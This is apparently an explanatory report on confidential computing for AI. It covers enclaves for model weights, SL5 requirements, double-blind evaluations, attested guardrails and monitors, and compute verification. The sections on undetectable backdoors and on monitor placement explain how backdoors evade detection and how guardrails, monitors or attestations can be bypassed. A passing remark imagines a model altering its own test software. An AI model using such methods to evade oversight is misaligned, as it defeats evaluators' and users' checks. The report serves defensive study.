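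*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for SL5, a level that the non-profit task force behind it wants developers to be able to reach by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", using "enclave" in a broader sense. Each one is an isolated network in a single building, where the machines run only tested and signed code.

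The draft also requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave, so that a theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying two terabytes would take 23 days. Some of RAND's experts had called this measure incredibly useful, while others had called it ineffective.

Thiergart and colleagues find that the accelerators on sale do not meet SL5. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor's TEE to isolate their memory, and vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Current products also cannot stop an attacker from combining individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data.

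### The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design for confidential inference. It builds on the key release described in the first section by adding the steps before and after it.

1. *Preparing the model.* The owner encrypts the weights and the architecture, meaning the order and layout of the model's calculations. Ordinary cloud storage is then good enough for the encrypted files.
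2. *Building the loader.* The owner and the cloud company can both read the loader's source code, and ideally the public can too. It contains no secrets and nothing specific to one model. Each party checks that the binary matches the source.
3. *Launching.* The cloud company's software starts the enclave, and the key server releases the decryption key once it has checked the loader's attestation.
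4. *Loading the model.* The loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator.
5. *Answering.* The user's device checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt. The loader decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

The design is only as secure as the key server, and each possible location for it has a drawback. A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the owner's cloud account could change the service's policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the enclave. The owner could run a key server on its own machine, but would then have to secure it and check attestations correctly, which is difficult. Putting the key server inside the enclave satisfies RAND's condition for SL4, but some enclaves have no storage that survives a restart.

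The owner also has to withdraw old loaders. If the key server still accepts a loader with a known flaw, an attacker can launch that version, wait for the server to release the key to it, and exploit the flaw to read the weights. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a model has to be loaded.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's own version. Most of its inference software stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often. A small loader runs in a separate virtual machine and looks to the other software like an accelerator. It accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, which means several engineers have reviewed them.

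Anthropic did not yet have a well-established way to share encrypted memory with accelerators, so it planned to rely on its data-centre suppliers for physical security and the hypervisor. It described the work as early-stage and made no promises about products.

### What companies run in 2026

Several companies now use enclaves for AI, though not all do so to protect weights. According to NVIDIA, Dell and SpaceXAI use them to protect proprietary weights on business customers' premises, and Deepgram does the same for speech models and the recordings they process. Apple, which mainly wants to protect its users' data, is extending Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in Google's cloud. NVIDIA says this lets systems verify the servers before sending them sensitive data.

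The Canadian developer Cohere likewise says neither it nor the cloud company can see what customers send to its Model Vault service. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model, so independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. This would make the loader public, as the reference design recommends.

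NVIDIA says protected inference runs at up to 98% of normal speed, which is a best-case figure from the company that sells the chips. In January 2026 it announced protection for a whole rack of GPUs, with deliveries starting in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an explainer from around the start of 2026, NVIDIA's GPUs appeared to be the only accelerators with confidential computing on the chip itself. Google's TPUs did not support it, and Amazon's Trainium had no equivalent memory encryption. Anthropic uses all three kinds of chip, and the explainer points out that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip they run on.

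Some of the tools are still at the demonstration stage. In September 2026, the security company OPAQUE released an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

### Weights as an encrypted payload

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes an encrypted model as inert, "a cryptographic payload", until it reaches a verified enclave. Rutkowska's imagined malware also paired a readable loader with an encrypted payload. In both cases, attestation identifies the loader but not the payload.

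NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that an infrastructure provider cannot assume a model owner's workload is benign, since it might contain malicious code or try to break into the host. NVIDIA's architecture therefore runs each workload in its own virtual machine, which confines the workload but does not reveal its contents.

A sealed model nevertheless differs from sealed malware in ways that make it less worrying.

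#### Weights are data

Model weights are numbers that the loader multiplies and adds in a fixed pattern, whereas a malware payload consists of instructions and can do whatever the processor allows an enclave to do. Weights alone could not carry out an attack like SGX-ROP, because they cannot open a network connection or overwrite the host's memory. They can only affect the model's output, which can still do damage if other software acts on it.

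The loader determines how fixed the pattern is. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the architecture also arrives encrypted. If the architecture is just a few settings, such as the number of layers, the payload is still data. But if the loader will run any list of operations it receives, the payload is effectively a program. Anthropic's rule about signed programs addresses this because its engineers have at least read every program that runs, although outsiders have to trust the company's claim that they have.

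Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the part of the loader that reads model files could let an attacker use such a file to run arbitrary code inside the enclave. A model's owner has little reason to attack its own loader, but a user who distrusts the owner would want that part of the code to be short and well tested.

#### The loader can report their hash

A loader can hash the weights as they arrive and include the hash in its attestation. The owner can publish the hash without revealing the weights. A user could then confirm that today's model is the one that an outside laboratory tested last month, which is impossible with an ordinary online service.

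This works only if the developers write the loader to report the hash. The loader should also report anything else that changes the model's answers, such as hidden instructions the owner adds to each prompt. The WhatsApp audit showed that an attestation can be valid even when an unmeasured setting defeats its purpose.

#### Their owner has another copy

The owner can study the original weights with any tools and for any length of time, and can lend them to an auditor. A malware author also has another copy of the payload, but can't be expected to report what the payload does.

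This safeguard therefore depends on the owner's honesty and diligence. It may be enough for a hospital that buys a sealed model from a reputable developer, but not for a treaty inspector who suspects the developer, because the developer could supply a harmless copy and run a different model. A hash in the attestation would expose the substitution.

### Undetectable backdoors

Matching hashes show that two sets of weights are identical, but not how the model will behave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a deliberate backdoor can go undetected even by someone who has the complete weights.

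In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, and sells this service to applicants. The bank tests the classifier on ordinary applications and finds it accurate.

Honest training produces a classifier *h* that labels each input 1 or −1, while dishonest training produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. For any input *x*, someone with the key can quickly compute a very similar input *x′* that gets the opposite label, *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h*. Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate results for detectors that can only query the model and detectors that can read it.

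#### When the detector can only ask questions

The query-only, or black-box, result applies to any model. It uses digital signatures, the technique that lets a browser verify a website. The dishonest trainer adds a hidden check to the model that only an input with a valid signature triggers. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree, so further testing does not help. Seeing some of the trainer's altered inputs doesn't enable anyone to make new ones. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most computer security already relies on.

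#### When the detector can read the weights

In the white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a backdoor can escape detection even when the detector sees the architecture, the weights and the training data. The proof applies only to much simpler models, whose single hidden layer consists of random numbers, including those built with a method called Random Fourier Features. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed procedure, except that the supposedly random numbers contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, related to those behind some modern encryption.

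This second result covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe a more serious limitation. In the Random Fourier Features version, someone without the key can find altered inputs that work even better than the trainer's, so the backdoor gives the trainer no special power even though it is undetectable.

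Bogdanov and colleagues also proved a stronger theorem. Their backdoor is a secret vector **z** that, when added to any input **x**, gives a quite different input that the model treats as almost identical. An attacker could use this to get something past a detection system. The backdoor works in deep networks, and even a backdoor detector with unlimited computing power can hardly distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the detectable difference is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring smaller factors, while the trainer's advantage over everyone else grows roughly as 2 to the power *n*/*m*.

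This theorem also requires that the network's first layer be a random matrix that training never changes, that the later layers neither amplify nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. The large language models that companies now seal do not have this kind of first layer.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), by Kalavasis and colleagues, proves a white-box result for language models. It applies after any training method, but the developer must then scramble the model with indistinguishability obfuscation, an advanced cryptographic technique that nobody can yet run efficiently enough for practical use. An auditor might also reasonably ask why the developer had scrambled the model.

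#### What this means for a sealed model

None of these theorems covers an ordinary large language model whose weights an auditor can read. That auditor might find a backdoor, but has no guarantee of doing so. The black-box theorem covers every model, so it applies when an auditor can only send prompts to a sealed one. Sealing the weights without giving the auditor a copy therefore removes the kind of access that might let the auditor find a backdoor.

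The theorems concern a trainer who plants a backdoor on purpose. They apply much less to accidental faults, because no secret key protects those. For most customers of a well-known developer, accidental faults are probably the greater worry, and the developer can look for them in its own copy of the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered removing a backdoor without finding it, and showed that the signature-based kind can survive further training. Adding random noise to every input can disable a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how much the trainer alters inputs to trigger it, but a trainer who expects the noise can make larger alterations. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) and concurrent research found that defence is possible in principle but can require an impractical amount of computation.

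Another approach is to verify that the training was done correctly, with random numbers the trainer did not choose. Mathematical proofs of correct training require far more computation than the training itself. For anyone willing to trust the hardware, an enclave could replace these proofs with less computation by running an agreed training program, drawing its own random numbers and attesting to both. This would help if the trainer only supplies computing power, but much less if the customer also relies on the trainer to choose the method.

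### Who can inspect what

The table compares a model running unprotected on a rented server with the same model sealed, assuming that the owner keeps a readable copy.

| | Before sealing | After sealing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | The weights, the prompts and answers, and the running program | The loader before launch, the encrypted files, and the timing and volume of traffic |
| Owner | The weights and the running program | Its own copy of the weights, but not the memory of the running enclave |
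| User | The answers | The answers, the loader's measurement, its source code if published, and the weights' hash if the loader reports it |
| Auditor | Whatever the owner and operator allow, including the running program | The loader's source code and measurement, and any copy of the weights that the owner provides |

Users lose nothing and may gain some evidence about what they are using. The cloud operator loses the most, because before sealing it could in principle check whether a customer was running a stolen model or one with its safety training removed. Afterwards it can only ask the customer, or refuse to run anything whose hash it doesn't recognise.

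### Sealing weights from their owner

For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention the stricter option of keeping the weights confidential from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot read them directly. A thief would gain nothing by bribing or hacking an employee, because no employee would have a copy. Google DeepMind set a similar goal for the highest security level in its 2024 safety framework. Weights should be "generally not accessible to humans, even non-unilaterally" (quoted by elsiejang1), meaning that even several employees acting together should not be able to get them.

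An owner could train the model on well-guarded ordinary servers, encrypt the weights and destroy the readable copy. This is simpler, but a thief could still steal the weights before the readable copy is destroyed, and outsiders would have to trust that no copy survived. The alternative is to train inside an enclave, which hardware has been slow to support. elsiejang1 notes that NVIDIA's Hopper chips do not support confidential computing for large-scale training, and that Blackwell is only beginning to.

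If the weights are sealed from the start, the owner has no other copy to study, which removes the best answer to the loader argument. The owner is much like Rutkowska's malware analyst, who knows the loader and can watch the enclave's output. Anyone who wants to examine the weights more closely has to send an approved program into the enclave.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues allows for such programs, since fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what a model's internal parts compute) both take place inside the Weight Enclave. But it requires all code that runs there to be tested and signed. Interpretability researchers often change their code after seeing a result, so formal approval of every change would slow them down considerably. It is also unclear whether the planned checks against combining authorised operations are practical for this kind of research.

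Under RAND's conditions for SL4, as elsiejang1 summarises them, inference code must not output intermediate values, which interpretability researchers study. These researchers would need a separate program with permission to analyse the values inside the enclave and release only the findings. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's "thinking tokens", the text in which it works through a problem, before its answers leave the enclave. Anyone outside who checks that text for signs of trouble would lose access to it.

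The owner could also lose the model. RAND's SL5 requirements include a policy of having no backup way to recover a key. If the key exists only in the memory of running enclaves, as in one workaround that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a long power failure could make a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars permanently unreadable.

In return, the owner would have better evidence of where the weights came from. A training enclave could attest to the training program, the hash of the data and the source of the random numbers. An owner cannot easily prove any of these afterwards for a model trained outside an enclave. This evidence would rule out some hidden tampering, but it would not show what the model had learned from the data.

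### Working without a debugger

Engineers usually debug a program by pausing it, recording its steps or reading its memory. An enclave blocks these methods because an attacker could use them to read the weights, and a protected accelerator likewise turns off memory dumps and performance counters. Enclaves can run in a debug mode that allows these methods again, but the key server must then refuse to release the key that decrypts the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, someone can probably also decrypt them outside the TEE.

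To reproduce a fault on an unprotected machine, the owner needs a readable copy of the weights and the input that caused the fault. In a confidential service, that input is encrypted. A user may be willing to send the prompt, but some faults appear only under the load of many simultaneous requests.

Developers can build logging into the loader instead, but they have to decide in advance what to record. Every record that leaves the enclave could carry users' data or fragments of the weights, so auditors would want as few records as possible. At SL5, RAND puts security ahead of keeping the service running. Its example is a rule that forbids engineers to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

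## Evaluation code and safety monitors inside an enclave

Sealing a model keeps out evaluators as well as thieves. Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, harmful answers or mistakes, and often need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. If the developer sees the questions, they may end up in the data that trains its next model, and a good score then means little. An enclave can hold both the weights and the questions without showing either to the other side, but each side must then keep its secret on the same machine as material it cannot read.

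### Why evaluators hide their questions

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of the 31 models tested. Questions can leak without any cheating, because an evaluator who uses a model's ordinary online service sends every question to the developer as readable text, some of which can accidentally end up in later training data. A contract or a promise to keep no logs lowers the risk, but the evaluator cannot check whether the developer kept to it.

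Evaluators avoid the problem with an open model by running the test on their own computers. Developers of leading models seldom allow this because the weights are valuable. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received such a model's readable weights to protect a benchmark.

### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for an auditor and a developer who do not trust each other.

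1. *Agreeing on the test.* The auditor settles the test code and questions with a regulator. The developer sees neither.
2. *Loading.* A new enclave starts from a public program. The developer and the auditor each check its attestation, and then send it the encrypted weights, test code and questions.
3. *Testing.* The program runs the test code against the model in a sandbox, which produces a single overall result.
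4. *Publishing.* The enclave signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
5. *Serving.* When the developer later offers the model to users, another enclave looks up the statement, hashes the weights it receives and shuts down if the hashes differ.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Enclave memory was limited, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, news summarization and responses to toxic messages.

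| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4 processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%. It roughly doubled the cost because it needs a larger rented machine, but most of the expense comes from running a language model without a GPU. Running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with a CPU running without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with a protected mode to reduce the overhead to around five times.

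Everyone involved has to trust the hardware vendor, which here is Amazon. The auditor could repeat the test on several vendors' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. However, the weights and questions would then be on all those machines, and a flaw in any one could expose them.

According to *Cove*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, existing designs need a new protocol for every kind of audit. The paper instead provides attested steps that auditors can combine and reuse. Its examples include benchmarks with hidden questions, a service that supplies attested evidence of its model's capabilities, and two parties who verify the capabilities of each other's models. The open-source version runs on Intel TDX, and its demonstration covers the hidden benchmark from start to finish.

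### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their prompts.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own evaluation, with private prompts meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the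 software that coordinates the two sides.

The AILuminate test ran on a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 GPU. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
2. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
3. If their programs have to work together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model or benchmark, so that each can write code without seeing the real thing.
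4. Each party uploads its private material and code, then reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party or parties they have agreed on.

AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. The technical report describes the method but gives no scores. It gives a slowdown of less than 5%, a figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. The team found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

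In an earlier and much less demanding trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that neither side had a real secret to protect. NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

#### What the evaluators still had to trust

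| Part of the system | What the evaluators took on trust |
|---|---|
| Google's software for running the model | That it did not copy the prompts, because outsiders could not inspect all of it |
| The virtual machine's operating system | That it matched the published source, because nobody can independently reproduce the exact build |
| The attestation service | That Google signed and checked the reports honestly |
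| The processor and GPU | That Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware kept Google out |

Google took less of a risk because the weights never left its own cloud, though it had to trust that the evaluators' code and PySyft would not release them.

Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude. But in this pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and the model's owner was not supposed to see the prompts. Google also guards the building, which matters because researchers have used physical access to extract keys from Intel TDX machines.

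The pilot still protects well against accidental leaks, which are probably the more common problem. Prompts that reach Google only in encrypted form won't end up in an ordinary log that someone later uses for training. The pilot protects less well against a company determined to see the questions, although Google seems unlikely to attack its own servers to read a benchmark.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also fits on a single GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, and Trask and colleagues leave evaluating them to future work. They speculate that enclaves could also make cybersecurity tests safer, because if a model altered its own test software, the software would no longer match the attestation and the machine would stop immediately. A measurement taken at launch would not detect such a change, so the enclave would also need measuring software that the model cannot alter.

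### What stops hidden code from leaking secrets

A dishonest evaluator might write test code that copies out the weights, and a dishonest developer might write code that copies out the questions. Each side would like to read the other's code before letting it run, but the code may contain trade secrets.

Schnabl and colleagues limit what can leave the enclave. The test code runs in a sandbox and produces one result. If the result is the number of correct answers to 500 questions, it has 501 possible values and conveys about nine bits of information. The compressed model in their prototype contains roughly 32 billion bits, so copying it out through test scores would take more than three billion audits. The limit works only if the public program enforces the format of the result, because the result comes from the hidden test code. Nine bits are still enough to reveal a small secret, such as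 whether the model has a particular feature.

In Google's pilot, AVERI received the model's full answers, so the pilot could not use a strict size limit. Trask and colleagues instead propose restricting what the code can do. Even a secret AI program consists of basic operations that free public libraries provide, such as adding and multiplying arrays of numbers. A developer can therefore black out the secret parts of its code while a tool confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can hide parts of the test code in the same way.

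This is a clever compromise, but the pilot did not fully test it. Google's model used some proprietary operations that no public library contains, and the team decided that replacing them would take too much engineering work. AVERI knew this when it went ahead with the pilot.

*Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal with a confusingly similar name, uses a program inside an enclave to examine the private code. The program's settings are public, and only its verdict on the code leaves the enclave. How much the verdict establishes depends on the method. A proof checker can establish that the code has a given property under stated assumptions, while a clean result from fuzzing, which runs code on many unusual inputs, shows only that nothing went wrong during that run.

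Hidden programs may also interfere with one another inside the enclave. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticizes Cocos AI, a platform for joint AI projects, for attesting to which programs and datasets are present without isolating the programs from each other or stopping them from colluding to send data out. 2cVM adds rules, which outsiders can verify, about which components may interact and what data they may release.

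Some evaluators want to examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Tinfoil (2026) describes a design for this by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank whose project runs on Tinfoil's enclave platform. The auditor can record the activity during a test and alter it to see what changes, while other controls restrict and monitor what the auditor takes away. This would restore some of the access that interpretability researchers lose when a developer seals a model. Leaks are also hardest to prevent in this case, because detailed recordings could reveal far more about the weights than a score does.

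### Is the deployed model the one that passed?

A developer could submit a cautious model for testing and then sell a different one. In *Attestable Audits*, the serving enclave prevents this by comparing the hash of the weights with the one in the published audit statement. It also signs a record that links each answer to the prompt, the model and the audit result. A user who receives a dangerous answer can show the record to a regulator as evidence that a model with a good score produced it.

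The comparison also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version or mixing up two sets of results. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the same method after an accident to prove in court that the car's model had been properly audited.

Any change to the weights changes the hash, so a developer who updates a model every few weeks would need a new audit each time. Compression also changes the hash, so the design includes an enclave that compresses the full model and attests that the small version came from it. The developer can then have the small version tested and deploy the large one. Schnabl and colleagues treat the small version's test results as a valid approximation of the large version's. In their own comparison, a 4-bit version answered 56.2% of the knowledge questions correctly and an 8-bit version 57.5%, excluding answers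 the software could not parse. Similar averages do not guarantee that two versions behave alike on the rare prompts that produce a dangerous answer, and a regulator worried about those prompts should insist on testing the version that users get.

Google's pilot did not address this problem. The procedure ends by shutting down the enclave, and Trask and colleagues describe no way for users of the public Gemini service to confirm that it runs the tested weights. Users have to trust Google on this, as they would after an ordinary evaluation.

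### Proving that a guardrail ran

Developers also run monitors, which are programs that check a model's inputs, outputs or use. A guardrail is a monitor that can block what it finds. A developer might advertise a guardrail but skip it to save money or run a weaker version, and users of an online service would not know.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a developer prove that a particular guardrail ran before a particular response. The guardrail is part of a public loader, which the hardware measures at launch. The loader then loads the developer's private AI agent, and all the agent's inputs and outputs have to pass through the loader. For each response, the enclave signs a statement containing the loader's measurement and a hash of the prompt and the response. The user can check the statement without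 seeing how the agent works.

The team tried the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which extracts factual claims from a response and checks them against the web.

| Task | Without an enclave | With an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
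| Llama Guard 3 safety check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 29.7% |
| Writing the response in the safety test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 seconds | 20.41 seconds | 27.8% |
| Writing the response in the factual test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 24.8% |

Producing the attestation took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took about 0.005 seconds. The paper gives an average slowdown of 34%, but the four figures in its table average 30%. Times varied widely between messages, so neither average is precise. The enclave also needed a machine costing 19.2 cents an hour, about 18 times as much as the smallest ordinary machine that can run the agent. A person chatting with an agent would probably not mind the delay, and a business could easily afford the machine.

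The researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, and altered the attestation and the response a hundred times each. Verification correctly failed every time.

But a guardrail can run exactly as promised and still make many mistakes. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. Loki missed about a fifth of the false claims. Because the guardrail must be public, a dishonest developer can also study it for weaknesses. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that their system "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". They give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof along with misleading advice.

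Users may become less careful when they see a cryptographic proof. Most will never read the guardrail's code. Jin and colleagues want researchers to agree on a list of open guardrails that count as good practice, so that users can insist on one of them. This would help, but somebody would have to update the list as people find new weaknesses.

In the experiments, the guardrail's model was also outside the enclave. The loader sent messages to Llama Guard 3 through another company's online service and acted on the reply. The attestation therefore covered the code that called the model but not the model itself. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services. It would be better to run a model as small as Llama Guard 3 in an enclave too.

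### A monitor that both sides approve

Customers with confidential data may fear that a developer monitors too much. AI companies have good reasons to look for misuse, such as attempts to design a biological weapon. But a classifier that searches conversations for such attempts can just as easily search them for political opinions if someone changes its instructions, which customers can't see.

*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* proposes that the company and the customer jointly sign a monitoring plan, which neither can change without the other's signature. An open-source language model in an enclave then carries out the plan and rejects any query outside it. The general idea is called "auditor in a box" because the enclave and its model replace a human intermediary whom both sides would have to trust.

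A plan specifies the data each party will supply, the code and prompts that will process it, and the output. The output can be as small as one bit, such as a yes or no. Each run then reveals at most one bit about the customer, however badly the language model behaves.

An auditor in a box could help customers who insist that an AI company keep none of their data. Without stored conversations, the company can check messages only one at a time, and may miss a series of requests that look harmless individually but are dangerous together. With the auditor, the company would store the conversations encrypted, and only the enclave would have the key. The enclave could then search them for dangerous patterns without the company reading them. However, an attack on the enclave could expose months of conversations, a risk the company avoids if it deletes them.

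An outside auditor could use the same system to monitor an AI company long term. The auditor would first work inside the company to learn which questions are worth asking, such as whether the company trains on a certain kind of personal data. The enclave would then answer the chosen question yes or no every week, revealing only 52 bits a year. The auditor would have to return occasionally to confirm that the enclave still receives the company's real data, because attestation cannot show that the data are genuine or complete.

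The language model will sometimes raise a false alarm. A company that knows it is innocent can appeal by giving the enclave more context, which the enclave evaluates under rules both sides have signed. A public log records every appeal, so repeated attempts to change the model's verdict are visible.

A prototype can run example plans in a real enclave, but the two parties still have to agree on the wording of the prompts, and it is hard to predict how a language model will apply them to data that one side has never seen. If the model is open, both sides can test beforehand how it applies the prompts, but either side can also search for inputs that mislead it. A secret model would be harder to manipulate, but at least one party would have to trust a model it could not examine.

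### Where to run a monitor

These designs put the monitor in different places, which affects what it can see and who could interfere with it.

| Location | What the monitor can read | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model's enclave | Prompts, answers and, if the loader allows it, the model's internal activity | One attestation covers both the monitor and the loader | Other software in the enclave might tamper with it |
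| In its own enclave | Whatever the model's enclave sends | A fault in the model's software does not directly expose it | It misses anything the model's enclave fails to send |
| Outside any enclave | Timing and volume of traffic, and electricity use | It does not rely on the chip's keys | It cannot read encrypted conversations |

A monitor inside the model's enclave is the simplest to verify. If the loader passes every answer through the monitor, the enclave's measurement covers this rule, so a user can check it. Jin and colleagues warn that the private agent could bypass the guardrail if it could run commands in the enclave, and they suggest that developers supply only text prompts after launch. Sealed weights are data, so a monitor can share an enclave with them fairly safely if the loader is sound and the model has no tools that run code there.

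If an agent runs code, it is better to put the monitor in a separate enclave. Airlock, the system for confining agents described earlier, puts the supervisor in its own protected virtual machine for this reason. Separation also lets a company update the monitor without changing the model's software, and lets one monitor compare conversations from many machines. But somebody then has to check two attestations and confirm that the model's enclave sends the monitor everything it should.

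Gloria Z describes a design in which classifiers in the model's enclave check every input and pass suspicious conversations to another private system, which decides what to do about them under its own privacy rules. This seems sensible, because the classifiers are quick and the slower second system handles only a few messages. But it depends on the classifiers working well, and the figures for Llama Guard 3 suggest that they may not.

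A monitor outside any enclave can do little about the content of conversations unless users give up confidentiality, but it can measure activity that no enclave reports.

### The second virtual machine

An attestation describes one enclave and contains no information about what else is running on the same hardware. Users seldom need that information. Someone who sends a message to WhatsApp's AI service wants to know what happens to that message and does not care what Meta does with its other computers, whereas a treaty inspector cares about all of them.

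Gloria Z imagines a company that declares that its 10,000 GPUs run only approved models. The inspector has to establish that the company describes each job accurately, that each job follows the rules, and that the declarations leave nothing out. Attestation can help a great deal with accuracy and compliance, but much less with completeness, because the hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine next to the attested one. The two are isolated from each other, so the attested machine would pass every check whatever the other was doing.

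To show how much this matters, Gloria Z makes a rough estimate for chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations per second:

- All 10,000 chips together perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations per second.
- An undeclared 1% of this is 10¹⁷ operations per second.
- To reach 10²⁴ operations at this rate takes 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which Gloria Z rounds to 100.

The total of 10²⁴ operations is the "strict threshold" in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose fellowship programme supported the work. The company could therefore reach that limit in four months while honestly declaring 99% of its computing.

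The estimate assumes that the undeclared work runs at the chips' full speed. At 40% of full speed, it would take about 290 days. But many data centres are larger, and with 100,000 chips, the same 1% would reach the threshold in under 12 days.

In a year, 10,000 chips can perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so to rule out 10²⁴ hidden operations, an inspector would have to account for all but 0.3% of the total. Repairs, idle time and measurement errors could easily add up to more than that. An inspector may therefore need evidence about what the unexplained operations were, as well as how many there were.

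### Accounting for every chip

Requiring an attestation from every chip in the data centre would reveal chips that run no approved software, but it would not rule out other software running alongside approved software on the same chip. Gloria Z lists several ways to detect this.

| Method | What it could show | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | How much work each chip has done | Detailed counts can leak users' secrets |
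| Power and network meters | Whether activity in the building matches the declared work | It is unclear how much detail they can provide |
| Memory challenges | Whether the declared model is in a chip's fast memory | Inspectors need reliable time limits for each type of chip |
| Recomputation | Whether a declared job really gave the declared result | The inspector has to repeat some of the work |

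Counters on the chip are the most direct method, and a future chip could stop working after a licensed number of operations. But researchers have used existing performance counters to infer secrets from confidential virtual machines. This makes it unsafe to report a count for each millisecond, though a daily total might be safe.

Meters outside the chips avoid some of this risk. Training and inference produce different patterns of electricity use and network traffic, so an inspector might notice training in a data centre that has declared only inference. If training made up only 1% of the activity, finding it among the normal variations of a busy data centre would be much harder than noticing that the whole building had switched to training.

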